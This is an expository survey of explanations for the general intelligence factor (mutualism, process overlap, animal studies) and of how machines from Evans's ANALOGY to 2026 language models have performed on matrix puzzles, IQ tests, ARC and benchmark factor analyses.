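*K*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ = 0

so each process ends up at its own limit plus the help from the others. Written for all the processes at once, this is *x* = *K* + *Mx*, or

*x* = (*I* − *M*)⁻¹*K*

where *I* is the identity matrix. Neither the starting values nor the speeds of growth appear in the result.

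With only two processes that help each other with strength *c*, the equations are *x*₁ = *K*₁ + *cx*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *cx*₁. Their solution is

*x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *cK*₂) / (1 − *c*²)
*x*₂ = (*K*₂ + *cK*₁) / (1 − *c*²)

Both limits now affect both processes. If the limits are independent and have the same variance, the variance of each process is proportional to 1 + *c*² and their covariance (the average product of their distances from the mean) to 2*c*. The correlation is therefore

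2*c* / (1 + *c*²)

When *c* is 0.3, the correlation is 0.6 / 1.09 = 0.55. Two abilities that start with nothing in common end up correlating about as strongly as vocabulary and arithmetic did above.

With more processes, the help can be much weaker. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. Without interactions, the correlations were close to zero. When every interaction had a strength of 0.05, they were close to 0.5 and one factor fitted the data. A third simulation, with no interactions but with limits that correlated at 0.5 to imitate *g*, gave almost the same results. A few negative interactions made little difference. When the researchers set the interactions to 0.08 within four groups of processes and 0.02 between groups, the data required four factors with a general factor above them, much like the CHC hierarchy.

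In this model, a process can have a high loading on *g* either because it helps many other processes or because many others help it. So even if working memory has a high loading, improving it won't necessarily improve anything else.

Genetic data count somewhat against the strict version. Tests with higher loadings on *g* also tend to be more heritable, and van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only by letting the genetic influences on different limits correlate at 0.01 to 0.09. These correlations are small, but allowing them amounts to accepting a weak common cause.

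### Process overlap theory

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revived the sampling explanation in 2016 with process overlap theory, which specifies the mental processes that tests sample. Some processes, such as rotating a shape in the mind, are specific to one domain. Others are executive processes, which people use in every domain to keep a goal in mind or ignore distractions. Tests from different domains correlate because they share executive processes, and tests from the same domain correlate more because they also share specific ones.

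Tests can all correlate with one another even if no single process takes part in every test. For example, three tests might draw on three independent processes. The first test requires keeping a goal in mind and resisting distraction, the second requires resisting distraction and updating memory, and the third requires updating memory and keeping a goal in mind. Each test uses two processes and shares one with each of the other tests, so by Thomson's formula every correlation is 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5. A single factor with loadings of 0.71 fits these correlations perfectly, even though no process is common to all three tests.

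The theory differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. Conway and colleagues give the probability of a correct answer as a product with one term for each domain *l* that the problem involves:

*P* = ∏ 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*ₗ)), with *s*ₗ = Σ *a*ₗ(θ − *b*ₗ)

Here θ is the person's ability on one process, *b*ₗ is the difficulty of the problem in that domain, *a*ₗ is how sharply success depends on ability, and the sum covers every process in the domain that the problem requires. A strong process can make up for a weak one in the same domain but not in another, because the formula multiplies the terms for different domains.

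Suppose someone has a 90% chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50% chance of managing the executive part. Their chance of solving it is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. Perfect spatial ability would raise this only to 50%, whereas improving the executive part to 90% would raise it to 81%. Executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck. This would explain why complex reasoning tests load highly on *g* and why working memory is so closely related to fluid intelligence. It also implies that tests should correlate more strongly among less able people, whose performance is more limited by executive processes. Studies have not consistently replicated that pattern.

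The theory's main weakness is that its central processes remain vague. Conway and colleagues say that Kovacs and Conway deliberately treated the executive system as a black box because research on attention offers no agreed list of its components. Conway and colleagues also compared a simulation of the theory with an established model of executive functions in three existing datasets, and the two did not match. They attribute the mismatch largely to methodological problems in earlier studies.

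Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021) tested the idea of overlap more directly in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, using data on 228 adults aged 18 to 30. If different executive processes produce different correlations, sustained attention and selective attention should each account for a part of the positive manifold that the other does not. Instead, the two forms of attention and speed of decision accounted for what the correlations had in common, which looks more like a single common influence. But the study covered only two kinds of attention, both measured by reaction time, and defenders of a theory that does not specify which processes matter can always appeal to others.

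### Equivalent models

Van der Maas and colleagues found that a mutualism model with equal interactions implies the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings, and needs no more parameters. No sample, however large, could tell these two models apart. But if the processes formed a circle, with each one helping only its neighbours, no factor model would be equivalent.

Model fit can therefore rule out particular versions of an explanation, but it is a poor guide to the mechanism. Van Bork et al. point out that much research on general factors compares models that are nearly indistinguishable statistically but radically different in meaning, so small chance differences between samples can lead to very different theories.

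Network models, a recent example, replace the factors with direct links between tests. Each link is the correlation that remains between two tests after controlling for all the others. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) fitted such a network to data from a Wechsler test, and it fitted better than the factor models. Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, treat the same method as suited to process overlap theory. If a good network fit is compatible with two rival theories, it cannot show which is right. The 2017 network also had an advantage, because the researchers dropped its non-significant links after looking at the data, while the factor models followed the publisher's theory.

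Gilles Gignac argued in 2016 that, under mutualism, some groups of tests should remain correlated after allowing for *g*, unless the interactions between abilities happened to fall into just the pattern that one general factor can summarise, which he thought unlikely. He found no such leftover correlations in several datasets. Van der Maas and Kan (2016), in *Comment on "Residual group-level factor associations"*, replied with simulations showing that his main premise was incorrect. The earlier simulations with 16 processes suggest why, since many weak interactions averaged out into something close to a single factor without careful tuning.

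The accounts may also be compatible. Deary and colleagues (2016), in *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, suggest that *g* might be an index at the biological level but is probably a real cause at the psychological level. Many unrelated features of the brain could together determine one psychological capacity. In 2017, van der Maas and colleagues combined mutualism, sampling and a few especially influential processes in one model. Such a mixture is plausible but harder to refute, because each mechanism can explain what another cannot.

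### Observations that could separate the accounts

The theories differ more clearly about what happens when something changes:

| | Lasting improvement in one ability | Correlations in early childhood | Injury affecting one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General cause | No gain elsewhere unless *g* itself rises | Present once *g* affects performance | Other abilities survive if *g* does |
| Random sampling | Large gains on other tests | Present whenever tests overlap | Most other tests suffer |
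| Mutualism | Small gains that build up over time | Weak at first, then stronger | Other abilities can survive in adults |
| Process overlap | Broad gains only from executive processes | Depend on which processes the tests require | Broad loss after executive damage, otherwise narrow |

Training studies are the clearest evidence against random sampling. Vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.56, so if training improved all of vocabulary's elements equally, arithmetic scores would rise by 56% as much as vocabulary scores, measured in standard deviations. Researchers do not find transfer on this scale. In *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of "Far Transfer"*, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined the results of 87 publications. People improved on memory tasks similar to those they had practised, but their reasoning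 did not convincingly improve. A defender of sampling could reply that practice teaches tricks for one task without changing the elements.

These results are less of a problem for mutualism. In the model with 16 processes and interactions of 0.05, raising the limit of one process raises each of the others by only a sixth as much. If training improved working memory by half a standard deviation, reasoning would improve by about 0.08 standard deviations, and a study would need more than two thousand people in each group to detect that reliably. If training raises a process without raising its limit, the gain fades as the process returns to its equilibrium. Failed training programmes do not refute *g* either, since they may not have changed it.

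Schooling has larger effects than training. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) compared models of data on 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a battery of tests at about 70. The best model, which adjusted for the score at 11, linked education directly to particular tests instead of to *g*. This suggests that education improves specific skills without changing a common cause, but it doesn't show that no such cause exists.

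Evidence on development fits mutualism less well, because mutualism implies that the positive manifold takes time to emerge. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, estimated the strength of the general factor in 5,200 people aged two and a half to 90. The factor's strength rose only slightly up to about age ten, and differences in the number of subtests given at each age accounted for much or all of that rise.

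In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues had allowed for an early *g*. When they raised the strength of the interactions from 0.05 to 0.065, the general factor reached its full strength before average ability had begun to rise. But at that strength, with 16 processes, the equilibrium formula puts the average process at 40 times its own limit and the correlations at 0.99, far above those in real test batteries. Slightly stronger interactions would make ability grow without end.

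The better defence of mutualism is that abilities may already have become correlated by the age of two and a half. Researchers who tested infants at 7 and 12 months found much lower correlations between tasks than in older children. Nancy Bayley found that scores in the first three years had essentially no correlation with scores at 18. Both results fit mutualism, but they would also be unsurprising if *g* existed from birth, because infant tests measure very different things from later tests.

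Following the same children over time is more informative, because mutualism implies that high ability in one area should speed up growth in another. Kievit and colleagues found this for vocabulary and reasoning, and Hofman (2024) reports a replication in which the model described the data accurately only when it included such links. In both studies, measurement error can produce the same pattern. Hofman also allows that *g* may operate alongside these effects.

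Evidence from brain injury best distinguishes sampling from mutualism. If correlations arise during development, as mutualism proposes, two abilities can depend on each other in childhood and work separately in adults. For example, people need short-term memory to learn a skill, but not to perform it once it is automatic. An adult could therefore lose one ability and keep the other intact. Hebb's contrast between brain damage at birth and in adulthood fits mutualism, but Cattell's investment theory also explains it.

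The most direct evidence for a general cause would be a measurable property of the brain that correlates perfectly with *g*. Van der Maas and colleagues say that finding one would be the best way to refute mutualism. Nobody has found one in a century of looking. This failure somewhat favours explanations without a general cause, but it does not establish any of them, and the mechanisms they propose have only partial support.

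### General factors in animals

Researchers first applied *g* beyond people in studies of animals, which led to the same dispute. In *Individual Differences in the Expression of a "General" Learning Ability in Mice* (2003), Matzel, Han and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding a platform in water, telling odours apart and learning to avoid something unpleasant. The tasks made different demands on the senses, movement and motivation. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variance.

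The 38% figure is less impressive than it looks, because with five unrelated tasks and only 56 animals, the first principal component would account for nearly 30% of the variance by chance. If the 38% is read as a first component, it corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.22, roughly half the average in the four-test example.

Arden and Adams (2016), in *A general intelligence factor in dogs*, tested 68 border collies. The dogs had to find their way round barriers to reach food, follow a person's pointing and choose the larger of two amounts. Those that got round the barriers quickly also tended to choose correctly. The general factor accounted for 17% of the variance, well below the usual share in people.

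Results for chimpanzees are less clear. *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees* (Herrmann, Hernández-Lloreda and colleagues, 2010) compared 106 chimpanzees with 105 two-year-old children on 15 tasks and did not find a single general factor in either group. The chimpanzees had a spatial factor and one other factor, while the children had separate spatial, physical and social factors.

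Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined such studies in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* The average of 555 correlations between cognitive tasks was 0.185, which they considered weak support for general intelligence. Unreliable measurement may make the relationship look weaker than it is, since researchers can't tell animals to concentrate. If each task had a reliability of 0.5, Spearman's correction would double the average to 0.37.

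Animals' scores may also correlate positively for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A hungry dog will hurry round a barrier and pay attention to food, while a frightened mouse may do badly at everything. Matzel and colleagues found that body weight and general activity explained little of the differences in learning, but mice that explored more also learned better. Exploration could be a sign of ability, a cause of learning or a lack of fear. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) concluded that the findings in rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still have to validate this reading of the factor.

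Experiments can help explain the correlations, and they are easier to carry out on mice than on people. Light, Kolata and colleagues (2010) report in *Working Memory Training Promotes General Cognitive Abilities in Genetically Heterogeneous Mice* that trained mice did better across five learning tasks, and that the benefit was smaller when the training demanded less selective attention. Studies of people have mostly failed to find such broad transfer. The result supports a shared process that training can improve, but it is consistent with both process overlap theory and a single general cause, because both allow attention to affect many tasks.

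A factor can also come from differences between species. In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (2011), Reader, Hager and Laland compiled published reports of behaviour such as tool use, innovation and social learning in 62 primate species. One component accounted for more than 65% of the variance. This result doesn't show whether an individual chimpanzee that is good at using tools is also good at learning from others. Species differ in brain size, diet and way of life, any of which could affect several behaviours at once. A similar problem arises with AI models that differ in size and release date.

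## Machines on matrix puzzles and IQ tests, 1964 to 2026

Factor analysis needs scores from many test takers, but researchers can give a single machine a test made for people and compare its score with human scores. They have done this since the 1960s, and machine scores have risen from about the level of a high school student to above almost everyone's. It is less clear what the scores measure, because a machine may have been given a ready-made description of the puzzle or trained on a million practice problems.

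### Geometric analogies

In the early 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program for questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five figures?" Most of his problems came from American college aptitude tests. Evans (1964), in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, works through one in detail. Figure A is a dot above a triangle that has a small rectangle inside it. In figure B the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. Figure C is a dot above a larger shape that has a Z inside it. These are the possible answers:

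| Answer | What it shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | The dot above the shape, with the Z inside |
| 2 | The Z to the left of the shape |
| 3 | The Z inside the shape |
| 4 | The dot above the shape |
| 5 | The Z alone |

ANALOGY matched the parts of A with the parts of B and wrote a rule that removed the dot and moved the rectangle from inside the triangle to its left. The rule removed one part and kept two, which excluded answers 1 and 5. For each remaining answer, the program loosened the rule just enough that it also turned C into that answer. Answer 2 required the smallest change, because the program only had to stop specifying which shapes were involved. ANALOGY therefore chose answer 2, as did everyone Evans had asked.

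In Spearman's terms, the program educed a relation from A and B, but it tested the answers on offer instead of producing the correlate itself. Evans noticed how much this mattered when he changed one of the answer figures in another problem and ANALOGY picked the same answer number as before, but by a different rule.

Evans estimated that ANALOGY could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 problems in a typical test. The median ninth grader solved 17, and the median twelfth grader solved 20. He had not given the program a complete test, and he had written the descriptions of the figures by hand, as lists of coordinates for the lines and arcs. But the program itself split the figures into objects and worked out which were inside or above others, so it did more of the visual processing than the 1990 simulations of students solving Raven's matrices. Evans valued it mainly as a model of how a problem-solving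 program could describe its subject matter and choose suitable methods, and he did not claim that it was intelligent.

### An average IQ from 960 lines of code

Four decades later a much simpler program got an average score on whole IQ tests. In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) gave twelve tests to a program of about 960 lines. The program searched each question for keywords, such as "next" and "sequence", to identify its type. For a series of numbers, it checked for patterns that test writers often use, such as adding or multiplying by a constant. Another common question asks for letters that finish one word and start the next, as in "wi..nt". The program searched a word list until it found letters that completed both words, such as "se" for "wise" and "sent".

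Its average IQ was 96. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but only 59, 60 and 84 on three others. According to Sanghi and Dowe, it did well on tests of mathematics and pattern recognition and badly on tests of language and general knowledge.

Sanghi and Dowe also helped the program by reformatting most of the questions by hand before entering them. When it could not take in a question, as with pictures, they gave it the average score from guessing, such as a quarter of a point for a question with four options. They had not yet written any method for matrices, comparisons, codes or finding the odd one out.

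They suggested that one could either attribute intelligence to the program or conclude that IQ tests are easy to automate because giving one takes little more than a list of questions with known answers. Unlike a conversation with a judge, an IQ test allows no follow-up questions about an answer.

The second conclusion is more convincing. A person's score on a few number series is evidence of their other abilities only because of the positive manifold, and this program's skill at number series didn't even carry over to other IQ tests.

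In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged computer scientists to have a computer take a new set of intelligence tests that he and other specialists would develop. He doubted that anyone would accept soon. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernandez Orallo (2012) replied that Sanghi and Dowe's 2003 program had already taken up the challenge. This is only partly true, because Detterman wanted a unique set of tests, and Sanghi and Dowe had conceded that their program would fail a test with unfamiliar types of question.

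### Networks trained on a million matrices

Neither program learned from practice. Neural networks have to, and they need far more problems than Raven's few dozen. For *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), Barrett, Hill and colleagues therefore wrote software to generate matrices, drawing on the types of rule that Carpenter and colleagues had identified. Each matrix used one to four rules, such as a progression in the size of the shapes. The researchers trained networks on 1.2 million of these problems. Unlike the earlier programs, the networks received the puzzles as images.

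Standard image-recognition networks did poorly. A new design, the Wild Relation Network, did best. It placed each of the eight possible answers in the matrix in turn, compared every pair of cells and combined the comparisons into a score, then chose the answer with the highest score. It solved 62.6% of new problems of the same kinds it had trained on, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

Barrett and colleagues then tested the network on problems that differed from its training in specific ways:

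| What was new in the test | New problems like those in training | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Shades and sizes between familiar ones | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Pairs of familiar rules never seen together | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Shades and sizes beyond the familiar range | 69.3% | 17.2% |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |

In the last case the network did no better than chance, although it had learned the same rules for other features, including the colour of lines. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that a person who can apply a rule to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes. They concluded that their networks were solving a very different problem from people who take Raven's test, and thought publishing a human score for comparison would be misleading.

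In *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (Jahrens and Martinetz, 2020), a network scored 98.0% on the same collection of problems, improving on the earlier 62.6% for familiar kinds of problem. Near-perfect performance after training on a million examples is a different achievement from solving matrices at first sight, as people taking Raven's test must do.

### Choosing an answer without the matrix

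Barrett and colleagues also trained a network that saw only the eight possible answers and never the matrix. It should have done no better than chance, but it got 22.4% right.

The problem was worse in RAVEN, another large collection, published in 2019. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *I-RAVEN-X*, explain that its software made each wrong answer by changing one feature of the correct one. The correct answer therefore had the most common value of every feature. Here is an invented example in which the correct answer is a large black square:

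| Answers made by changing one feature | Balanced answers |
|---|---|
| Large black square | Large black square |
| Small black square | Small black square |
| Medium black square | Large white square |
| Large white square | Large black triangle |
| Large striped square | Small white square |
| Large black triangle | Small black triangle |
| Large black circle | Large white triangle |
| Large black diamond | Small white triangle |

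In the left column, six answers are large, six are black and five are square, so anyone can pick out the large black square by choosing the most common features, without seeing the puzzle. In the right column, each size, colour and shape appears exactly four times, so counting doesn't reveal the answer. I-RAVEN, a corrected version of the collection, balances its answers in a similar way.

A high score on the original RAVEN could thus come from reasoning about the matrix, from counting features in the answer options, or from both. Some people also work from the answer options, but training adjusts a network to whatever raises its score over thousands of problems, so it can pick up regularities that the test's designers never noticed. The simplest control is to hide the matrix and see whether the score falls to chance. Another is to have the test taker produce the answer instead of choosing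 one.

### GPT-3 and the digit matrices

Large language models made it possible to test a machine that nobody had trained specifically on matrices. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-3, a model from OpenAI that could process only text. They invented a version of Raven's matrices made of digits, as in this simple case:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
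|---|---|---|
| 1 7 | 3 7 | 5 7 |
| 2 4 | 4 4 | 6 4 |
| 3 9 | 5 9 | ? |

The left digit rises by two along each row and the right digit stays the same, so the answer is 7 9. Harder problems combined up to three rules or required logical operations on sets of digits.

Without examples or instructions, GPT-3 did better than the average of 40 university students on every type of problem, both when writing the answer and when choosing it from a list. When it wrote the answers, its odds of being right were 1.9 times the students'. Some students did better than GPT-3, and one solved every problem.

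GPT-3's errors also resembled the students'. Both did worse when a problem had more distinct rules or when matching digits appeared in different positions. Across problem types, GPT-3's accuracy correlated with the students' at 0.39, and the correlation was 0.70 on another task with strings of letters. Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3.

The similar errors are suggestive, but a correlation of 0.39 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The order of difficulty also differed from that in Raven's advanced test. Progressions were the easiest rules for the students Carpenter and colleagues studied, but they made digit matrices harder for both people and GPT-3. However, Webb and colleagues found that people's error rates on the digit matrices were close to those on the standard matrices.

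They also acknowledged that using digits removed part of the work for GPT-3. Someone looking at one of Raven's figures has to separate shape from shading and decide which elements belong together. In a digit matrix, the features are already separate and in order.

### Altered alphabets

The letter strings led to a longer dispute. In a typical problem, *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, and the solver has to change *i j k l* in the same way, which gives *i j k m*. GPT-3 did better than students on these problems too. But the alphabet appears often in its training data, so the model might have relied on familiar sequences.

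Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested this by shuffling the alphabet. Suppose the new order begins *x y l k w b f z t n j*. If *x y l k* changes to *x y l w*, the last letter has moved on one place, so *b f z t* should become *b f z n*. They also used steps of two places, which would give *b f z j*. A solver who understands "the next letter" should be able to apply it to any alphabet, but GPT-3 did worse on the altered problems.

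In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested 263 people and three OpenAI models in a larger study. They reordered between 2 and 20 letters or replaced the letters with symbols. On simple problems, people's accuracy stayed high while the models' fell sharply. The gap narrowed on more complex problems because people also did badly. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives the overall accuracy in their letter-string experiments as 75.3% for people, 48.8% for GPT-3 and 45.2% for the newer GPT-4.

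Webb, Holyoak and Lu answered the first of these criticisms in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They pointed out that the digit matrices were new, so GPT-3 could not have seen them in training. They argued that the shuffled alphabets were difficult because they required counting. To apply a step of two places, a solver has to find a letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at counting.

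To test this explanation, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the letters' positions and did about as well as people. Of its errors, 46% followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

This shows that GPT-4 could solve such problems with a tool, but it doesn't establish that counting was the obstacle. The researchers told the version without code to give only the answer, whereas the version with code usually reasoned at length before answering. Either the code or the reasoning could have raised the score. They also gave the version with code only 60 problems at each step size, so its accuracy has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points either way.

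Two other findings are hard to explain by counting. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet. The researchers also moved the blank in the digit matrices from the bottom right corner to a random cell. This made no difference to people, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. When the blank comes last, a model can answer by continuing the text, as it was trained to do. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected the models or the people. GPT-3 and GPT-4 evidently had some ability to find abstract patterns, but they depended more than people did on the form of the problem.

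### Newer models on the same tests

The weakness with altered alphabets has since disappeared in the best models. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 problems each in one shuffled alphabet:

| Model | Steps of one place | Steps of two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
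| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in an earlier study averaged 51.5% on the harder version, which uses steps of two places, and four of the five models did better. This shows that language models can do the task, but not how GPT-3 solved the original problems. The test has also lost some of its novelty because its problems come from an already published benchmark. A stronger test would use a new alphabet for each problem.

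The averages also hide differences between types of problem. With steps of two places, Qwen3.8-27B solved 3% of the problems that required replacing an out-of-sequence letter, but about 75% of the rest. Long and colleagues say their data do not reveal the cause.

Results on matrix problems in text have followed a similar pattern. Camposampiero and colleagues lengthened the rows from three cells to ten and raised the maximum value from 10 to 1,000. On rules that involved addition or subtraction, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 73.6% to 8.4%. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, an early-2025 model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, fell only from 74.8% to 65.8%.

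The researchers then imitated imperfect eyesight by adding ten irrelevant features to each cell and replacing each exact value with a set of probabilities. DeepSeek R1 chose the right answer only about 23% of the time, and OpenAI's o3-mini 17%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. Newer models may do better, but the result shows how much a score on neatly written-out matrices can depend on someone else having already picked out the relevant features and their exact values.

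Camposampiero and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 in which language models did consistently worse on matrices when they received pictures instead of text. Models that generate video have also attempted the puzzles. According to *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025), OpenAI's Sora 2 did well on progressions of shapes and numbers but had difficulty with rotations and combinations of rules, and another model failed completely.

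*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) separates the two demands by presenting 140 matrices as images and 200 as text. On the text problems, models write the answer themselves, so they can't use clues in the answer options. The paper treats the matrices as the standard measure of fluid intelligence, an assumption that comes from research on people.

### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

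The networks that trained on a million matrices illustrate a general difficulty with measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A chess program can beat every human player and be unable to do anything else. He proposed that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much it practised. For a system that reaches a given level of skill at one task, the core of his formula is

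difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The numerator is larger when the task goes further beyond what the system encountered during practice. The full formula averages this ratio over many tasks, giving more weight to the more valuable ones.

Suppose two systems learn a new game equally well. For both, the difficulty is 0.6 and prior knowledge is 0.2. If the first needs experience of 0.4, its ratio is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1. If the second needs 5.8, its ratio is 0.6 / (0.2 + 5.8) = 0.1. A skill test would rate the systems as equal, but on Chollet's definition the first is ten times as intelligent.

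Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because Chollet defined them by the length of the shortest possible computer programs, which no general method can find. He therefore designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to keep the formula's denominator small. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, then draw the result for a new grid.

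ARC's tasks are meant to require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count, and each has its own rule. Like Raven's matrices, ARC requires people to infer a relation from examples. But it has no answer options to exploit, and practice on a short list of rules should not be enough to solve it.

For several years ARC was hard for language models. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) cites early reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, and suggests that letting models compute for longer before they answer may make such puzzles unreliable as tests. Chollet and colleagues introduced a harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, and reported that o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%.

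The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with interactive environments that resemble small video games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

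These gains show that AI models can now do a kind of task they could not do months before. They are weaker evidence about intelligence in Chollet's sense. An ARC score measures skill, while Chollet's definition compares skill with the prior knowledge and experience used to acquire it, which remain unknown for these models. The models may have become better at learning unfamiliar games, or their developers may have trained them on many similar ones. The 30-point difference between the two setups also means that the score depends on both the model and its setup, much as GPT-4's results on shuffled alphabets depended on whether it could run code.

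### An IQ of 136

The website Tracking AI puts language models on the human IQ scale. Its founder, Maxim Lott, uses a public test from Mensa Norway, a branch of the high-IQ society. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the test's 35 questions correctly. Lott also wrote a second set of questions and kept it off the internet, in case the public ones were in the models' training data.

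CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3 scored 136 on the public test but 116 on an unpublished one. Contamination could explain the 20-point gap, but so could a difference between the tests, for example if the unpublished questions were harder than their scoring allowed for.

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the unpublished test, according to a Taiwanese news report, ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). It was the first model to exceed 130 on this test, and a version that took the test with images did equally well. Claude Fable 5 came next with 130. Because the test is unpublished, contamination is a less likely explanation for these scores, although testing a commercial model requires sending the questions to the company that runs it.

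A modern IQ score shows where a person stands relative to other people. Test publishers give the test to a large sample, then set the average at 100 and usually the standard deviation at 15. An IQ of 136 is therefore 2.4 standard deviations above average, and fewer than one person in a hundred scores higher. A machine given an IQ of 136 has answered as many questions correctly as a person at that level would. That is an achievement, and the comparison is a useful way to describe how hard the test is.

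An IQ score depends on the comparison sample as well as on the test taker. Matrix scores rose so much that a result that was outstanding for a British 20-year-old in 1962 was only average in 1992. Tracking AI's second test is unpublished, so outsiders cannot easily check how it converts right answers into IQ points. If that test is about as short as the public one, one more right answer could raise a high score by several points.

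Psychologists infer much more from a person's IQ than how many puzzles the person solved. Someone with a score of 136 will probably also have a large vocabulary and do well at school, because IQ, vocabulary and school performance are correlated in the population used to set the norms. That population includes no language models, so researchers can't use the norms to predict what else a model with the same score is likely to do well, or whether it will do badly at things that a person with an IQ of 136 would find easy. To find out, they have to compare models with one another across many tests.

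## General factors found in language models, 2023 to 2026

To compare models across many tests, researchers repeat Spearman's analysis of schoolchildren, with language models in place of the children and benchmarks in place of the tests. They make a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then correlate the columns and look for factors.

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes the two extreme results such an analysis could give. In the first, every benchmark measures a separate, uncorrelated ability, which the paper calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards. In the second, a single factor accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common. Every study described below found strongly positive correlations, so the first extreme is wrong, but it is harder to say how close the truth is to the second.

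Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes much faster than a human population. Public leaderboards also contain many near-copies, because anyone can download an open model, adjust it slightly and upload it under a new name. Counting each copy separately treats closely related models as independent.

### Three factors among 29 early models

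Burnell, Hao and colleagues carried out the first study of this kind in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They took published results from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, for 29 models released between 2020 and January 2023, including several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. They dropped tasks with missing scores or no clear cognitive basis, which left 27. The average correlation between these tasks was 0.56.

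A method that weighs a model's fit against its simplicity favoured three factors. Burnell and colleagues let the factors correlate and named them after the tasks with the highest loadings:

| Factor | Typical tasks |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | Answering questions about a passage, summarising news articles |
| Reasoning | School mathematics problems, finding abstract patterns |
| Language modelling | Predicting the next word of ordinary English text |

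Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variance (33%, 31% and 17%). The factors' names are interpretations, and some tasks don't fit them. Recognising toxic comments, which Burnell had classified in advance as comprehension, loaded 0.83 on the reasoning factor. Questions from the American law school admission test, which he had classified as fluid reasoning, loaded only 0.46 on it.

The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly. Its comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected this because they had only 29 language models from which to estimate the 351 correlations between the 27 tasks. They therefore repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and again found three factors with similar loadings.

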